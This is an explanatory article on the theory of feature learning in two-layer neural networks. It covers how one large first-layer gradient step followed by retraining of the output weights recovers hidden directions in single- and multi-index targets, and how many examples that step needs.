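# How one gradient step on the first layer, followed by retraining, can find a hidden direction in data

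## What is the two-stage procedure, and what is it meant to learn?

A two-layer neural network forms many weighted sums of its input numbers, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds up the results using a second set of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the output fits a set of labelled examples. In many problems with a large number of input variables, the answer depends on only a few combinations of them. A common explanation for the success of neural networks is that training finds those combinations, a process called feature learning. Feature learning is hard to analyse in networks trained the usual way, so since 2022 theorists have studied a simplified procedure in which they take one large gradient step on the first set of weights, then hold those weights fixed and train only the second set.

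Two papers set out that version. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) uses it to show that a network can learn certain polynomials from far fewer examples than methods with fixed features. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to calculate how much a single step improves on a random first layer. Their procedures differ in some important details.

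### Targets with a hidden direction

Each input x is a vector of d numbers drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Its label y is a target function of x plus some noise. A single-index target has the form g(u·x), where u is a fixed vector of length one, called the hidden direction, and g is a function that takes one number and returns one number. The product u·x is the sum of the entries of x, weighted by the entries of u. The learner receives n pairs (x, y) but doesn't know u or g.

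Suppose d = 100 and the target is (u·x)² − 1. The label is large when x lies far out along u in either direction, and close to −1 when x has almost no component along u. Someone who knew u could plot y against u·x and see a parabola. Without knowing u, they could still fit a general quadratic polynomial in 100 variables, but that has 5,151 coefficients, and a general polynomial of degree four has about 4.6 million. Damian and colleagues point out that learning arbitrary polynomials of degree p takes at least on the order of d^p examples, so the benefit of finding u first grows quickly with the degree.

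A multi-index target depends on a handful of directions: f*(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), with r much smaller than d. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) traces the model back to statistics papers of the 1960s. A learner can hope to recover only the subspace that the directions span, because different sets of directions can describe the same function. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular, the product (u₁·x)(u₂·x) equals half the difference between the squares of v₁·x and v₂·x, where v₁ and v₂ are the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Since the two expressions are equal for every x, no data could favour one pair over the other.

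Gaussian inputs make the problem clean but somewhat artificial. Their distribution is the same in every direction, so all the structure is in the target, as Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) note in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. Unlabelled data therefore cannot reveal u, however much of it there is.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

How hard u is to find depends on the shape of g. The standard way to measure this is to write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, of which the first few are

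H₀(z) = 1, H₁(z) = z, H₂(z) = z² − 1, H₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

For a standard Gaussian z, the average of H_i(z)H_j(z) is i! when i = j and zero otherwise. Each coefficient of g can therefore be computed from a single average, c_i = E[g(z)H_i(z)]/i!, using the convention of Moniri and Hassani (2026) in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*. The example target contains only H₂. The cube z³ equals H₃ + 3H₁, so it has a linear part in this expansion even though z³ has no explicit linear term.

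The information exponent of g is the degree of the first non-constant term in its Hermite expansion with a non-zero coefficient. It is 1 for z³ and for any steadily increasing function such as tanh, 2 for z² − 1, and 3 for z³ − 3z. The exponent has little to do with how complicated g is. A polynomial of degree twenty can have exponent 1, and adding a small multiple of z to z³ − 3z lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.

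Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the term in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, with a definition that looks different. They considered an expected loss that depends on the current guess w only through its correlation m = w·u with the hidden direction u, and took the degree of the first non-zero term in its Taylor expansion around m = 0. Bruna and Hsu explain that the two definitions agree because, for a unit vector w, the average of g(w·x)g(u·x) is a sum of terms proportional to m^k, one for each degree k that appears in g.

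The factor m^k also indicates how hard u is to find. A random unit vector has a correlation m of about 1/√d with u, which is 0.1 in the example. The factor is then 0.1 for a linear term, 0.01 for a quadratic term and 0.001 for a cubic term.

### The network and the random features model

The network is

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j),

with a sum over m hidden neurons. The vectors w_j form the first layer, the numbers b_j are biases, and the numbers a_j are the output weights, or head. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function; Damian and colleagues use the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The squared loss is the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the n examples. A gradient step computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight in the opposite direction, by the derivative times a step size η.

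When the first layer is fixed, the network is a linear combination of m fixed functions of x. The squared loss is then convex in the output weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. But Ba and colleagues point out that when the output weights are fixed, the loss is not convex in the first-layer weights.

One way round the harder problem is to leave it alone. In a random features model the first layer keeps its random initial values and training touches only the output weights. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖a‖² on the size of the output weights. If Φ is the table of neuron outputs, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, the solution is

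a = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀy,

so fitting the head amounts to solving one linear system. The weakness is that the features have nothing to do with the target. When n, d and m grow at the same rate, a random features model learns only the linear part of the target, Moniri and Hassani recall, and on (u·x)² − 1 it does no better than predicting zero everywhere.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Damian and colleagues insert one gradient step before the head is fitted. At initialization, half of the neurons get a vector w_j with Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so that its length is about one, together with an output weight of +1 or −1 and a bias of zero. The other half are copies of these neurons with the opposite output weights, so each pair cancels and the network outputs exactly zero for every x. The error on each example at the first step is therefore minus its label. This pairing is a convenience,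 and they note that a small random start without it also works.

The first lines of the algorithm deal with the labels:

α = (1/n) Σ y_i, β = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, then y_i ← y_i − α − β·x_i.

This subtracts the mean and the linear part of the labels. For Gaussian inputs, the expected value of β is E[g′(z)]u, so β already points along the hidden direction whenever the information exponent is 1. Bruna and Hsu present it as arguably the simplest estimator of u. Damian and colleagues remove the linear part so that the step responds to the quadratic part of the target. If the linear part stayed in the labels, it would push every neuron along the same line and overwhelm the weaker quadratic signal. For (u·x)² − 1, both α and β are zero apart from sampling error (with 10,000 examples, β has a length of about 0.14), so the subtraction changes very little.

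Next comes the only update that the first layer ever receives:

W⁽¹⁾ = W⁽⁰⁾ − η(∇L + λW⁽⁰⁾), with λ = 1/η.

W is the matrix whose rows are the w_j, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The λW⁽⁰⁾ term is weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero. Its effect is mild in ordinary training, but setting λ to 1/η cancels the initial weights exactly and leaves W⁽¹⁾ = −η∇L. The random start then affects W⁽¹⁾ only through the gradient. The step size η is of order √d up to logarithmic factors, so roughly 10 in the example, which compensates for a gradient of order 1/√d.

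The algorithm then redraws every bias from N(0, 1), which gives the output layer a varied set of functions to combine. After that, it trains only the output weights, using gradient descent with an ordinary amount of weight decay. This amounts to ridge regression on the new features σ(w_j·x + b_j). The "one step" in descriptions of this work refers only to the first layer, and the algorithm trains the output weights for as many steps as needed. The final prediction adds α + β·x back to the network's output.

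The guarantee covers polynomial targets, with the further condition that the average Hessian of f* (its average matrix of second derivatives) has rank r. For a single-index target, this means that the H₂ coefficient of g is not zero. For a target with several hidden directions, it means that every direction in their span must appear in the quadratic part. The example target meets this condition, but (u·x)³ − 3(u·x) does not, because its average second derivative is zero.

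Damian and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a small problem with d = 10 and the target H₂/2 + H₄/(4√3), evaluated at u·x. Half of this target's variance is in degree two and half in degree four. With only 100 neurons, and with noise as large as the signal, the excess error fell almost to zero once there were enough examples. If the network had learned only the quadratic term, half of the error would have remained. The result fits the intended account, in which the quadratic term is used to find u and the head then fits the whole curve. Ten dimensions is an easy test, though, because a random unit vector already has a correlation of about 0.3 with u.

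### The version of Ba and colleagues

Ba and colleagues take the same kind of step but leave the labels unchanged. They use no weight decay in the step, so each new weight vector is the old random one plus a learned component. Their network has no biases, and it doesn't need twin neurons because its output weights are small enough to make the initial output nearly zero.

| | Damian and colleagues | Ba and colleagues |
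|---|---|---|
| Labels | minus their mean and linear part | unchanged |
| First layer after the step | the gradient term alone | initial weights plus the gradient term |
| Biases | zero, then new draws from N(0, 1) | none |
| Fitting the head | gradient descent with weight decay | ridge regression on fresh data |
| Part of the target that guides the step | quadratic | linear |
| Number of examples | at least of order d² | proportional to d |

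Using fresh data for retraining makes the proof easier. After the gradient step, the first layer depends on the examples that produced it, so in a regression on those same examples, the features and inputs would no longer be independent. Ba and colleagues avoid this by drawing a second training set of the same size, and they suggest viewing the first stage as pretraining on separate data. Damian and colleagues reuse the data in their main theorem, which makes their bound larger. They think a more careful analysis could remove this increase.

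The difference in how the two procedures treat the linear part matters more. With n proportional to d, the step of Ba and colleagues aligns the first layer with the linear component of the target, which Algorithm 1 removes before its gradient step. The target (u·x)² − 1 has no linear component, so their version gains nothing over random features. One gradient step can therefore find the hidden direction in both procedures, but for different targets and with different amounts of data.

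Both versions are still used. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) take one first-layer step with zero biases, draw new biases uniformly from an interval, and then train the head. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) follows Ba and colleagues, using one part of the data for the gradient step and another for the ridge regression.

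### Why theorists split the training

Training the two layers separately makes each stage mathematically tractable. At the start, the weights are independent of the data and the network's output is zero or close to it. The gradient for a neuron is then an average, over the examples, of the label times a known function of x_i and w_j, and for Gaussian inputs such averages have an explicit formula. A second gradient on the same examples is much harder to describe because the weights now depend on those examples. Once the first layer is fixed, the remaining problem is convex, so training is certain to find the best weights for the head. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the first layer for many steps instead of one, but they still rely on convexity in the second stage and call it essential there.

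The two-stage procedure differs from practice, where all layers usually train together. Damian and colleagues left joint training to future work because they considered the dependencies it creates between layers difficult to control. According to Bruna and Hsu, nearly all of the later theory they survey covers training one layer at a time or with one layer moving much faster than the other. The exception they name is Glasgow's proof for a standard network with standard training, which covers a single target on Boolean inputs. Moniri and Hassani describe layer-wise training as common in modern optimisation practice. Cornacchia and Massoulié, who train both layers jointly in their experiments, call their own procedure a "stylized layerwise simplification". That seems the fairer description of taking one step and then freezing the layer.

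Even in this simplified form, it is not obvious why the procedure should work, because the neurons contain no information about u before the step. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random unit vector has a correlation with u above 0.5 in absolute value is less than one in a million, so a network with a thousand neurons will almost certainly not have one that close to u. Theorists call it weak recovery when an estimate keeps some fixed correlation with u as the dimension grows, and Ben Arous and colleagues note that a random guess achieves this with a probability that shrinks exponentially in the dimension.

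The gradient step is a single average over the data, not a search. Each example contributes a multiple of its input vector, which typically has a length of about 10 but a component along u of only about 1. For (u·x)² − 1, the most obvious average of this kind, β, tends to zero because x and −x have the same label. Yet with enough examples, the new weight vectors lie mostly along u. The puzzle is how one average, computed at random weights, can pick out that direction in a hundred dimensions.

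## Why does the first gradient point towards the hidden direction?

A ReLU neuron outputs zero when w·x is negative, so its gradient contains a factor that removes those examples. This leaves exactly one member of each pair x and −x, so the two can't cancel as they do in the plain average β, which lacks this factor.

Suppose d = 100 and w happens to have a correlation of 0.1 with u. About 58% of the inputs with u·x = 2 then lie on the neuron's positive side, compared with 42% of those with u·x = −2. Both groups have large labels, so the average of label times input over the positive side tilts towards +u. In directions perpendicular to u, the label does not depend on the input's component, and the positive and negative labels almost cancel. For a neuron with u·w = −0.1, the average tilts towards −u. A small accidental correlation between the initial weights and u is therefore enough to produce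 a signal, and the rest of this section works out how strong it is.

### From the loss to a single average

The population gradient is the gradient of the loss averaged over infinitely many examples. For the squared loss, the chain rule gives

∇L = E[2(f(x) − y) a_j σ′(w_j·x) x]

for the weights of neuron j. At initialization f(x) = 0, and the label noise averages to zero because it is independent of x. This leaves

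∇L = −2a_j E[f*(x) x σ′(w_j·x)].

No other neuron appears in this expression, so each neuron's first step does not depend on the others. For ReLU, σ′ equals 1 on the positive side and 0 elsewhere. Rescaling w does not change which side an input is on, so we can assume w has length one.

### Stein's lemma

Stein's lemma is an identity about Gaussian variables. If x is a standard Gaussian vector and h is a function that does not grow too fast, then

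E[x h(x)] = E[∇h(x)].

In one dimension, this follows from integration by parts. The Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so the integral of z h(z)φ(z) equals the integral of h′(z)φ(z). In d dimensions, the same argument works for each coordinate.

The lemma replaces a factor of x, which can point anywhere, with a derivative. This helps because the target changes only when x moves within the hidden subspace. For a single-index target, ∇f*(x) = g′(u·x)u, which is a multiple of u at every x. Setting h(x) = f*(x)σ′(w·x) and using the product rule gives

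E[f*(x) x σ′(w·x)] = E[σ′(w·x)∇f*(x)] + E[f*(x)σ″(w·x)] w.

The average that contains ∇f* lies in the hidden subspace, whatever w is. Everything else lies along w. With one hidden direction and d = 100, the population gradient is therefore confined to the plane through u and w, and its component in the other 98 dimensions is exactly zero. (For ReLU, σ″ is a point mass at zero, where the slope jumps. The average E[f*(x)σ″(w·x)] then means 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, times the mean of f* over inputs with w·x = 0.)

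A similar formula holds later in training. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) derives the exact gradient of a two-layer network at arbitrary weights, for a target with one hidden direction. Each neuron's gradient combines that direction with the current weight vectors of all the neurons. The other neurons' weights appear in the gradient because the network's output is no longer zero.

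### The gradient as a series

To find how much of the gradient lies along u, we can expand both the target and the activation in Hermite polynomials. Applying Stein's lemma k times shows that E[g⁽ᵏ⁾(z)] = E[g(z)H_k(z)], so the average k-th derivative of a function is k! times its k-th Hermite coefficient. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff* (2026) uses the same identity for functions of many variables, with a factor of √(k!) because it normalises the polynomials differently.

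Let G_k be the average k-th derivative of g, let s_k be that of σ, and let m = u·w. The average of H_i(u·x)H_k(w·x) is k! mᵏ when i = k and zero otherwise. The two averages in the formula above then become

E[f*(x) x σ′(w·x)] = Σ_k (mᵏ/k!) (s_{k+1}G_{k+1} u + s_{k+2}G_k w), with k = 0, 1, 2, …

If the target has several hidden directions, the numbers G_k become arrays C_k that hold the average k-th partial derivatives of f*. C₀ is the mean of the target, C₁ is its average gradient, and C₂ is its average Hessian, written H. For ReLU, Damian and colleagues calculate s₁ = 1/2, s₂ = 1/√(2π), s₃ = 0 and s₄ = −1/√(2π). (Their main text describes these as coefficients of σ′, but their appendix shows that they belong to σ.) The series begins

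C₁/2 + C₀w/√(2π) + Hw/√(2π) − (wᵀHw)w/(2√(2π)) + …,

and the remaining terms come from parts of the target of degree four and above.

The terms shrink because a random w has components of only about 1/√d along the hidden directions, and each additional degree multiplies the term by another such component. C₁/2 doesn't shrink with the dimension, Hw is of order 1/√d, and a term with two factors of w is of order 1/d. Damian and colleagues point out that later terms contain more information about the target, but that it is harder to extract.

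The table gives the size of each contribution for a neuron with u·w = 0.1 and an output weight of ±1. In each row, the target is a single Hermite polynomial, scaled to a mean square of one.

| Target | Gradient along u | Gradient along w |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0.80 |
| linear, H₁ | 1.00 | 0 |
| quadratic, H₂ | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| cubic, H₃ | 0 | 0 |
| quartic, H₄ | 0.0007 | 0.00005 |

The first row shows why Algorithm 1 subtracts the mean of the labels. A mean of one would give each neuron a gradient of 0.80 along its own random w, seven times as large as the quadratic signal. The weight decay removes the random initial weights, and this gradient would put them back.

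The zeros in the cubic row come from using ReLU with zero bias. Its slope is 1/2 plus half the sign of w·x. If f* is odd, meaning f*(−x) = −f*(x), then f*(x)x is the same at x and −x while the sign of w·x flips, so the contributions from the varying part of the slope cancel. The constant 1/2 contributes only through the linear part of f*, and H₃ has no linear part. An activation with a non-zero s₃ would give a gradient along u proportional to (u·w)², which is 0.01 here.

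*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) builds on these lemmas to study how a few synthetic examples can replace a large training set.

### The linear part gives every neuron the same vector

When the target has a linear part, C₁ is the largest term that contains information about the hidden subspace. Stein's lemma gives C₁ = E[∇f*(x)] = E[x f*(x)], the vector that β estimates. It does not depend on w, so every neuron receives the same vector, multiplied by its own output weight. If we stack these gradients as the rows of a matrix, every row is a multiple of C₁, so the matrix has rank one.

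Ba and colleagues prove a version of this for finite data, with n, d and m growing at the same rate. They write the slope of the activation as σ′(z) = μ₁ + σ′⊥(z), where μ₁ is its average and σ′⊥ averages to zero. The gradient matrix then splits into three parts:

- A contains the constant slope μ₁. Its row for neuron j is proportional to a_j times the average of y_i x_i.
- B contains the varying slope σ′⊥.
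- C comes from the network's initial output, which is small but not exactly zero in their setup.

They prove in Proposition 2 that, with high probability, the gradient differs from A by at most a constant times log²n/√n, relative to the size of the gradient. The proof assumes a smooth activation with μ₁ ≠ 0. They add that the same description holds for other losses with a well-behaved derivative, such as the logistic loss.

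By "close to A", Ba and colleagues mean close in operator norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Their bounds allow the entries of B to add up to about as much as those of A, but A dominates in operator norm because it is concentrated in one direction while B is spread over many. B includes the Hessian term, which doesn't stand out from the sampling noise in B when n is proportional to d.

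A single shared vector is enough for a single-index target with a linear part, but it is a serious limitation when there are more hidden directions. Moniri and Hassani study sums of the form g₁(u₁·x) + g₂(u₂·x) + …, where the directions are perpendicular. They show that the shared vector's component along each u_k tends to the linear Hermite coefficient of g_k. For (u₁·x)³ + (u₂·x)³, both coefficients are 3, so the shared vector is 3(u₁ + u₂). Every neuron then moves along the line halfway between u₁ and u₂, so the step does not separate the two directions. If g_k has no linear part, u_k does not appear in the shared vector.

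### The average Hessian sends neurons to different places

Once the mean and the linear part are gone, Hw is the leading term. Damian and colleagues show that, with high probability over the random start,

∇L = −2a_j Hw_j/√(2π) + a remainder of order √r/d,

up to logarithmic factors, where r is the number of hidden directions. The second derivatives of f* are zero outside the hidden subspace, so multiplying w by H removes every component outside that subspace and stretches what is left. The largest part of the remainder points along the neuron's own w, which is mostly outside the subspace. Within the subspace, the error is only of order d^(−3/2) for a fixed number of hidden directions, compared with a signal of order d^(−1/2).

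For the example target scaled to variance one, f* = ((u·x)² − 1)/√2, the matrix of second derivatives is √2 uuᵀ at every x, so H = √2 uuᵀ and Hw = √2(u·w)u. With u·w = 0.1, the leading part of the gradient is

−2a_j × √2 × 0.1/√(2π) × u ≈ −0.11a_j u.

It has length 0.11 and lies along +u or −u, depending on the signs of a_j and u·w. Because g is quadratic, the series stops early, and the exact gradient is

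−(2a_j m/√π)(u − (m/2)w), with m = u·w.

This vector's correlation with u is 0.999 in absolute value, whereas w's was 0.1. A neuron that starts with u·w = 0.01 has a gradient that lies just as close to the line through u but is only a tenth as long. The random start therefore affects the sign and length of a neuron's gradient but barely affects the line it lies along. A step size of about 10 turns the gradient of length 0.11 into a weight vector of length 1.1. The twin neuron, which has the opposite output weight, ends up equally far along u in the opposite direction.

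With a single hidden direction, the linear part and the Hessian both move the neurons along the same line. The difference between them shows up when there are two directions. Writing x₁ for u₁·x and x₂ for u₂·x, consider

f* = x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂²,

a target that Dandi and colleagues use to study training with several steps. Its average gradient is u₁ + u₂, and its average Hessian is 2u₁u₁ᵀ − 2u₂u₂ᵀ, which has rank two. The table shows the leading part of −∇L, the direction in which gradient descent moves a neuron, for three neurons with output weight +1. Each pair of numbers gives the components along u₁ and u₂.

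| Initial components of w | Movement with the linear part removed | Movement with the linear part kept |
|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.05) | (0.16, −0.08) | (1.16, 0.92) |
| (0.10, −0.05) | (0.16, 0.08) | (1.16, 1.08) |
| (−0.02, 0.12) | (−0.03, −0.19) | (0.97, 0.81) |

With the linear part removed, the neurons move in clearly different directions, and any two of those directions span the hidden plane. If the linear part is kept, all three neurons move at 38 to 43 degrees to u₁, close to the shared vector's 45 degrees. The Hessian term is still present, but it is several times smaller than the shared vector, and its share falls further as d grows.

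Dandi and colleagues observed the same contrast in simulations. Each target was the sum of one Hermite polynomial applied to each of two hidden directions, and the activation was the same polynomial. They plotted the first gradients of 40 neurons in the plane spanned by the two directions. For H₁, all the gradients lay on the line halfway between the directions, both with 262,144 examples in 512 dimensions and with about 2.1 million examples in 128 dimensions. For H₂, the gradients spread out across the plane. This matches the formula, because H is then twice the identity on the plane, so each neuron moves along its own initial projection.

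### When the average Hessian misses a direction

The neurons can span the hidden subspace only if H has rank r, so Damian and colleagues assume that it does. The initial weights of r neurons almost surely have linearly independent projections onto the subspace, and multiplying by a rank-r H keeps them independent. If the rank is lower, every neuron misses the same directions, so adding more neurons does not help.

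A target with one quadratic and one cubic part is an example:

f* = (x₁² − 1) + (x₂³ − 3x₂).

The average second derivative of the cubic part is zero, so H = 2u₁u₁ᵀ, which has rank one although there are two hidden directions. For a ReLU neuron with components of 0.1 along both u₁ and u₂, the population gradient has a component of 0.16 along u₁ and about 0.0008 along u₂, so the step recovers u₁ but not u₂. A predictor that depends only on x₁ can explain at most a quarter of the total variance, because the quadratic part has variance 2 and the cubic part has variance 6.

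Changing the activation does not solve this in high dimensions. An activation with s₃ ≠ 0 gives the neurons a component along u₂, but it is smaller than the component along u₁ by a factor of order √d. Dandi and colleagues prove a general version. They define the leap index ℓ as the lowest degree, starting from 1, at which C_ℓ is non-zero, and assume that the activation also has a non-zero coefficient of that degree. With enough data, the hidden components of the neurons after one step then lie in the span of the directions that appear in C_ℓ, up to an error of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. That span is a line when ℓ = 1 and the range of H when ℓ = 2.

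Statisticians used the average Hessian to find hidden directions long before this work. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives H = E[f*(x)(xxᵀ − I)], where I is the identity matrix, so one can estimate H from examples without knowing any derivatives. Li's 1992 method of principal Hessian directions uses this idea. One variant only centres the labels, and the other uses the residuals of a linear regression. *On relative efficiency of principal Hessian directions* (Cheng and Zhu, 2017) shows that using residuals gives a smaller asymptotic variance in quadratic regressions, which is a separate reason to remove the linear part, as Algorithm 1 does. Statisticians also knew about the weakness with cubic trends. *Dimension Reduction via Marginal Fourth Moments in Regression* (2004) proposes a method for finding directions that least squares and principal Hessian directions might miss, focusing on cubic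 trends.

Damian and colleagues call the rank condition strictly necessary, based on a lower bound for targets H_p(u·x)/√(p!) with an unknown u. Two such targets, with directions u and v, have a correlation of (u·v)ᵖ. This correlation is tiny when u and v are almost perpendicular, and high-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. So averages of the label times a function of x, such as the population gradient at initialization, barely distinguish between these targets.

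The bound shows that some targets that violate the condition are hard, but not that all of them are. The function (u·x)³ also has H = 0, and its linear part alone would give every neuron a gradient along u. Algorithm 1's preprocessing, which helps with quadratic targets, subtracts that linear part and so removes the only usable signal. It leaves H₃(u·x), for which the population gradient of a zero-bias ReLU neuron is zero. So for the first step of Algorithm 1, a non-zero H matters more than a low information exponent.

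Even when H has full rank, some hidden directions can be much harder to detect than others in practice. For (x₁² − 1) + 0.01(x₂² − 1), H has rank two, and infinitely many examples would reveal both directions. But the signal along u₂ is a hundred times weaker than along u₁, so for most neurons the gradient lies almost on the line through u₁. Damian and colleagues account for this with a condition number κ, which grows as the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H shrinks. The number of examples their theorem requires grows with κ².

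## How many examples does one step need?

The previous section described the gradient as an average over infinitely many examples. With n examples, each neuron's gradient is that average plus a sampling error, which can easily be longer than the average. For the example target (u·x)² − 1 in 100 dimensions, it takes about 10,000 examples for the part of a typical neuron's gradient along u to be as long as the error. If the lowest term of the target were cubic, it would take about a million.

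### Signal and noise in one gradient

Apart from a constant factor, example i contributes the vector X_i = y_i σ′(w·x_i) x_i to a neuron's gradient. The label and the slope keep their ordinary size as d grows, but x_i has a length of about √d, so the length of X_i also grows like √d. Let g be the population average of X_i. The squared length of the average of n such vectors is the sum of all n² inner products X_i·X_j, divided by n². For two different examples, the inner product averages to ‖g‖². The other n products pair an example with itself and average to E‖X‖². Therefore

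E‖(1/n) Σ X_i‖² = (1 − 1/n)‖g‖² + E‖X‖²/n.

Dandi and colleagues use the same decomposition and prove that E‖X‖² lies between two constant multiples of d, so the noise has length of order √(d/n). The noise has no preferred direction, so each of the d coordinates has an error of about 1/√n.

The signal comes from the series in the previous section. A term of degree k in the target contributes a vector of order d^(−(k−1)/2) in the hidden subspace, because it contains k − 1 factors of about 1/√d. The ratio of signal to noise is

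d^(−(k−1)/2) / √(d/n) = √(n/d^k),

which reaches one when n = d^k. The table gives the figures for d = 100, ignoring constants.

| Lowest degree k | Signal | Signal-to-noise ratio with 10,000 examples | Examples for a ratio of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

The last row assumes an activation with a non-zero cubic coefficient. A ReLU neuron with zero bias has no cubic signal, so more examples would not help it.

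In the quadratic example, scaled to variance one, the noise has a length of about √(d/n) after Algorithm 1 subtracts the linear part of the labels. Without the subtraction, it would be about 1.4 times as long because the gradient would also contain the sampling error of β. A neuron with u·w = 0.1 has a signal of 0.11. With 1,000 examples, the noise is about 0.32, and the new weight vector has a correlation of roughly 0.3 with u. The correlation rises gradually, to about 0.75 with 10,000 examples and 0.96 with 100,000.

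The noise has the same length for every neuron, but the signal is weaker for neurons that start less correlated with u. A neuron that starts with u·w = 0.01 has a tenth of the signal, and with 10,000 examples its new correlation with u is about 0.1, no better than a random vector's. In 100 dimensions, about 8% of neurons start with a correlation within 0.01 of zero.

The same reasoning explains the factor κ² in Damian and colleagues' theorem, which requires n to be at least of order d²κ²r, up to logarithmic factors. If the signal along one hidden direction is a hundred times weaker than along another, the noise must also be a hundred times smaller, which takes 10,000 times as many examples.

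Most of the examples are needed because of errors in the coordinates unrelated to the target. With 1,000 examples, the signal of 0.11 is larger than the error of about 0.07 in the coordinate along u, so someone who knew u could detect the signal. But the gradient step moves the neuron along the whole vector, including the errors in the other 99 coordinates.

### The leap index and the limits of a single step

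The argument so far compares typical sizes. Dandi and colleagues turn it into two theorems about one "giant" step, which together show that d^k examples are necessary and sufficient, apart from small factors. They state the result in terms of the leap index ℓ, the lowest positive degree at which C_ℓ is nonzero.

For a single-index target, the leap index is the information exponent. For several hidden directions, it is the lowest degree in the target. The product x₁x₂ has ℓ = 2, and x₁x₂x₃ has ℓ = 3. The target (x₁² − 1) + (x₂³ − 3x₂) has ℓ = 2 because its first part has degree two, even though u₂ appears only at degree three. So the leap index tells us how many examples a step needs to find the first directions, and finding the others may take more.

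The negative theorem covers sample sizes that fall short of d^ℓ by a polynomial factor, n = d^(ℓ−δ) for some δ > 0. With high probability, the share of every neuron's weight vector that lies in the hidden subspace after the step tends to zero as d grows. The proof bounds the correlation with the subspace by about d^(−δ/2) when δ is at most 1. If δ is greater than 1, the step does not improve on the random start.

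For a quadratic target with n = d^1.5, δ is 0.5 and the bound is d^(−1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 0.32 for d = 100 and 0.1 for d = 10,000. The neuron is better aligned than a random vector, whose correlation would be 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. The step learns something even from too little data, but the alignment shrinks toward zero as d grows, so it falls short of weak recovery.

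The positive theorem applies when n is of order d^ℓ, the activation has a non-zero coefficient of degree ℓ, and the step size is large enough. The share of each neuron's squared length that lies in the hidden subspace is then at least a random amount whose distribution does not depend on d. Together, the neurons' components in that subspace span all the directions that appear in C_ℓ.

These results improve on the earlier work mainly by adding the lower limit. Damian and colleagues had proved that about d² examples are enough for the quadratic case. Dandi and colleagues show that the same step cannot succeed with fewer. Their proofs assume that the target has bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes z² − 1, although their experiments use polynomials like it.

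In simulations by Dandi and colleagues with 40 neurons and 128 dimensions, the gradients for the target built from H₃ picked out the hidden plane once n reached d³, or about 2.1 million examples. The target built from H₄ should need d⁴, or about 268 million, yet its gradients already showed a small spread in the plane at 2.1 million. They attribute this to the low dimension. The d^ℓ law describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, and the threshold is not sharp in a hundred or so dimensions.

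### One direction or a whole subspace?

Two results seem to conflict. Ba and colleagues find that one step adds a single direction to the first layer when n is proportional to d. Damian and colleagues find that one step recovers the whole hidden subspace when n is of order d². The larger number of examples explains only part of the difference.

Consider a target with a linear and a quadratic part in each of two directions:

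f* = x₁ + x₂ + (x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1).

The target function has leap index 1, so the shared vector u₁ + u₂ dominates every neuron's movement. More examples reduce the noise but not the shared vector, so even with unlimited data the neurons end up almost on one line.

Removing the linear part from the labels raises the leap index to 2, and the neurons can then spread out over the plane. But it also removes the only signal detectable with n of order d. The table shows which directions one step finds in each case.

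| | n of order d | n of order d² |
|---|---|---|
| Labels unchanged | u₁ + u₂ only | u₁ + u₂ only, with less noise |
| Linear part removed | none | the whole plane |

So learning a subspace takes both more data and different labels. Ba and colleagues work in the top left cell of the table, and Damian and colleagues work in the bottom right. A target with no linear part to begin with, such as (x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1), needs only more data.

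Dandi and colleagues compared the two versions in 512 dimensions, with 1,024 ReLU neurons and a target that applied H₁ + H₂/2 + H₄/24 to each of two directions. With unchanged labels, the test error fell below that of the best linear predictor once n was well above d, then stopped improving, even with about 1.2 million examples. The version with the linear part removed did worse at first and could not beat the linear predictor with n of order d. Near n = d², about 262,000 examples, it beat both the other version and a quadratic kernel method. With fewer than 1,024 neurons, it did not beat the kernel method.

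They also extend the subtraction to higher degrees. To find directions that first appear at degree k, one can estimate every Hermite coefficient of the target below degree k, subtract those terms from the labels before the step, and add them back to the final prediction. For (x₁² − 1) + (x₂³ − 3x₂), removing the quadratic part would let a step with about d³ examples find u₂, if the activation has a nonzero cubic coefficient. With d = 100, this means estimating about 5,000 quadratic coefficients, a small task compared with collecting a million examples.

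### Correlational statistical queries

The d^ℓ law applies to one step. Damian and colleagues prove a limit that also covers longer training, for a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent on the squared loss. Comparing the two helps show how much of the need for examples comes from taking only one step.

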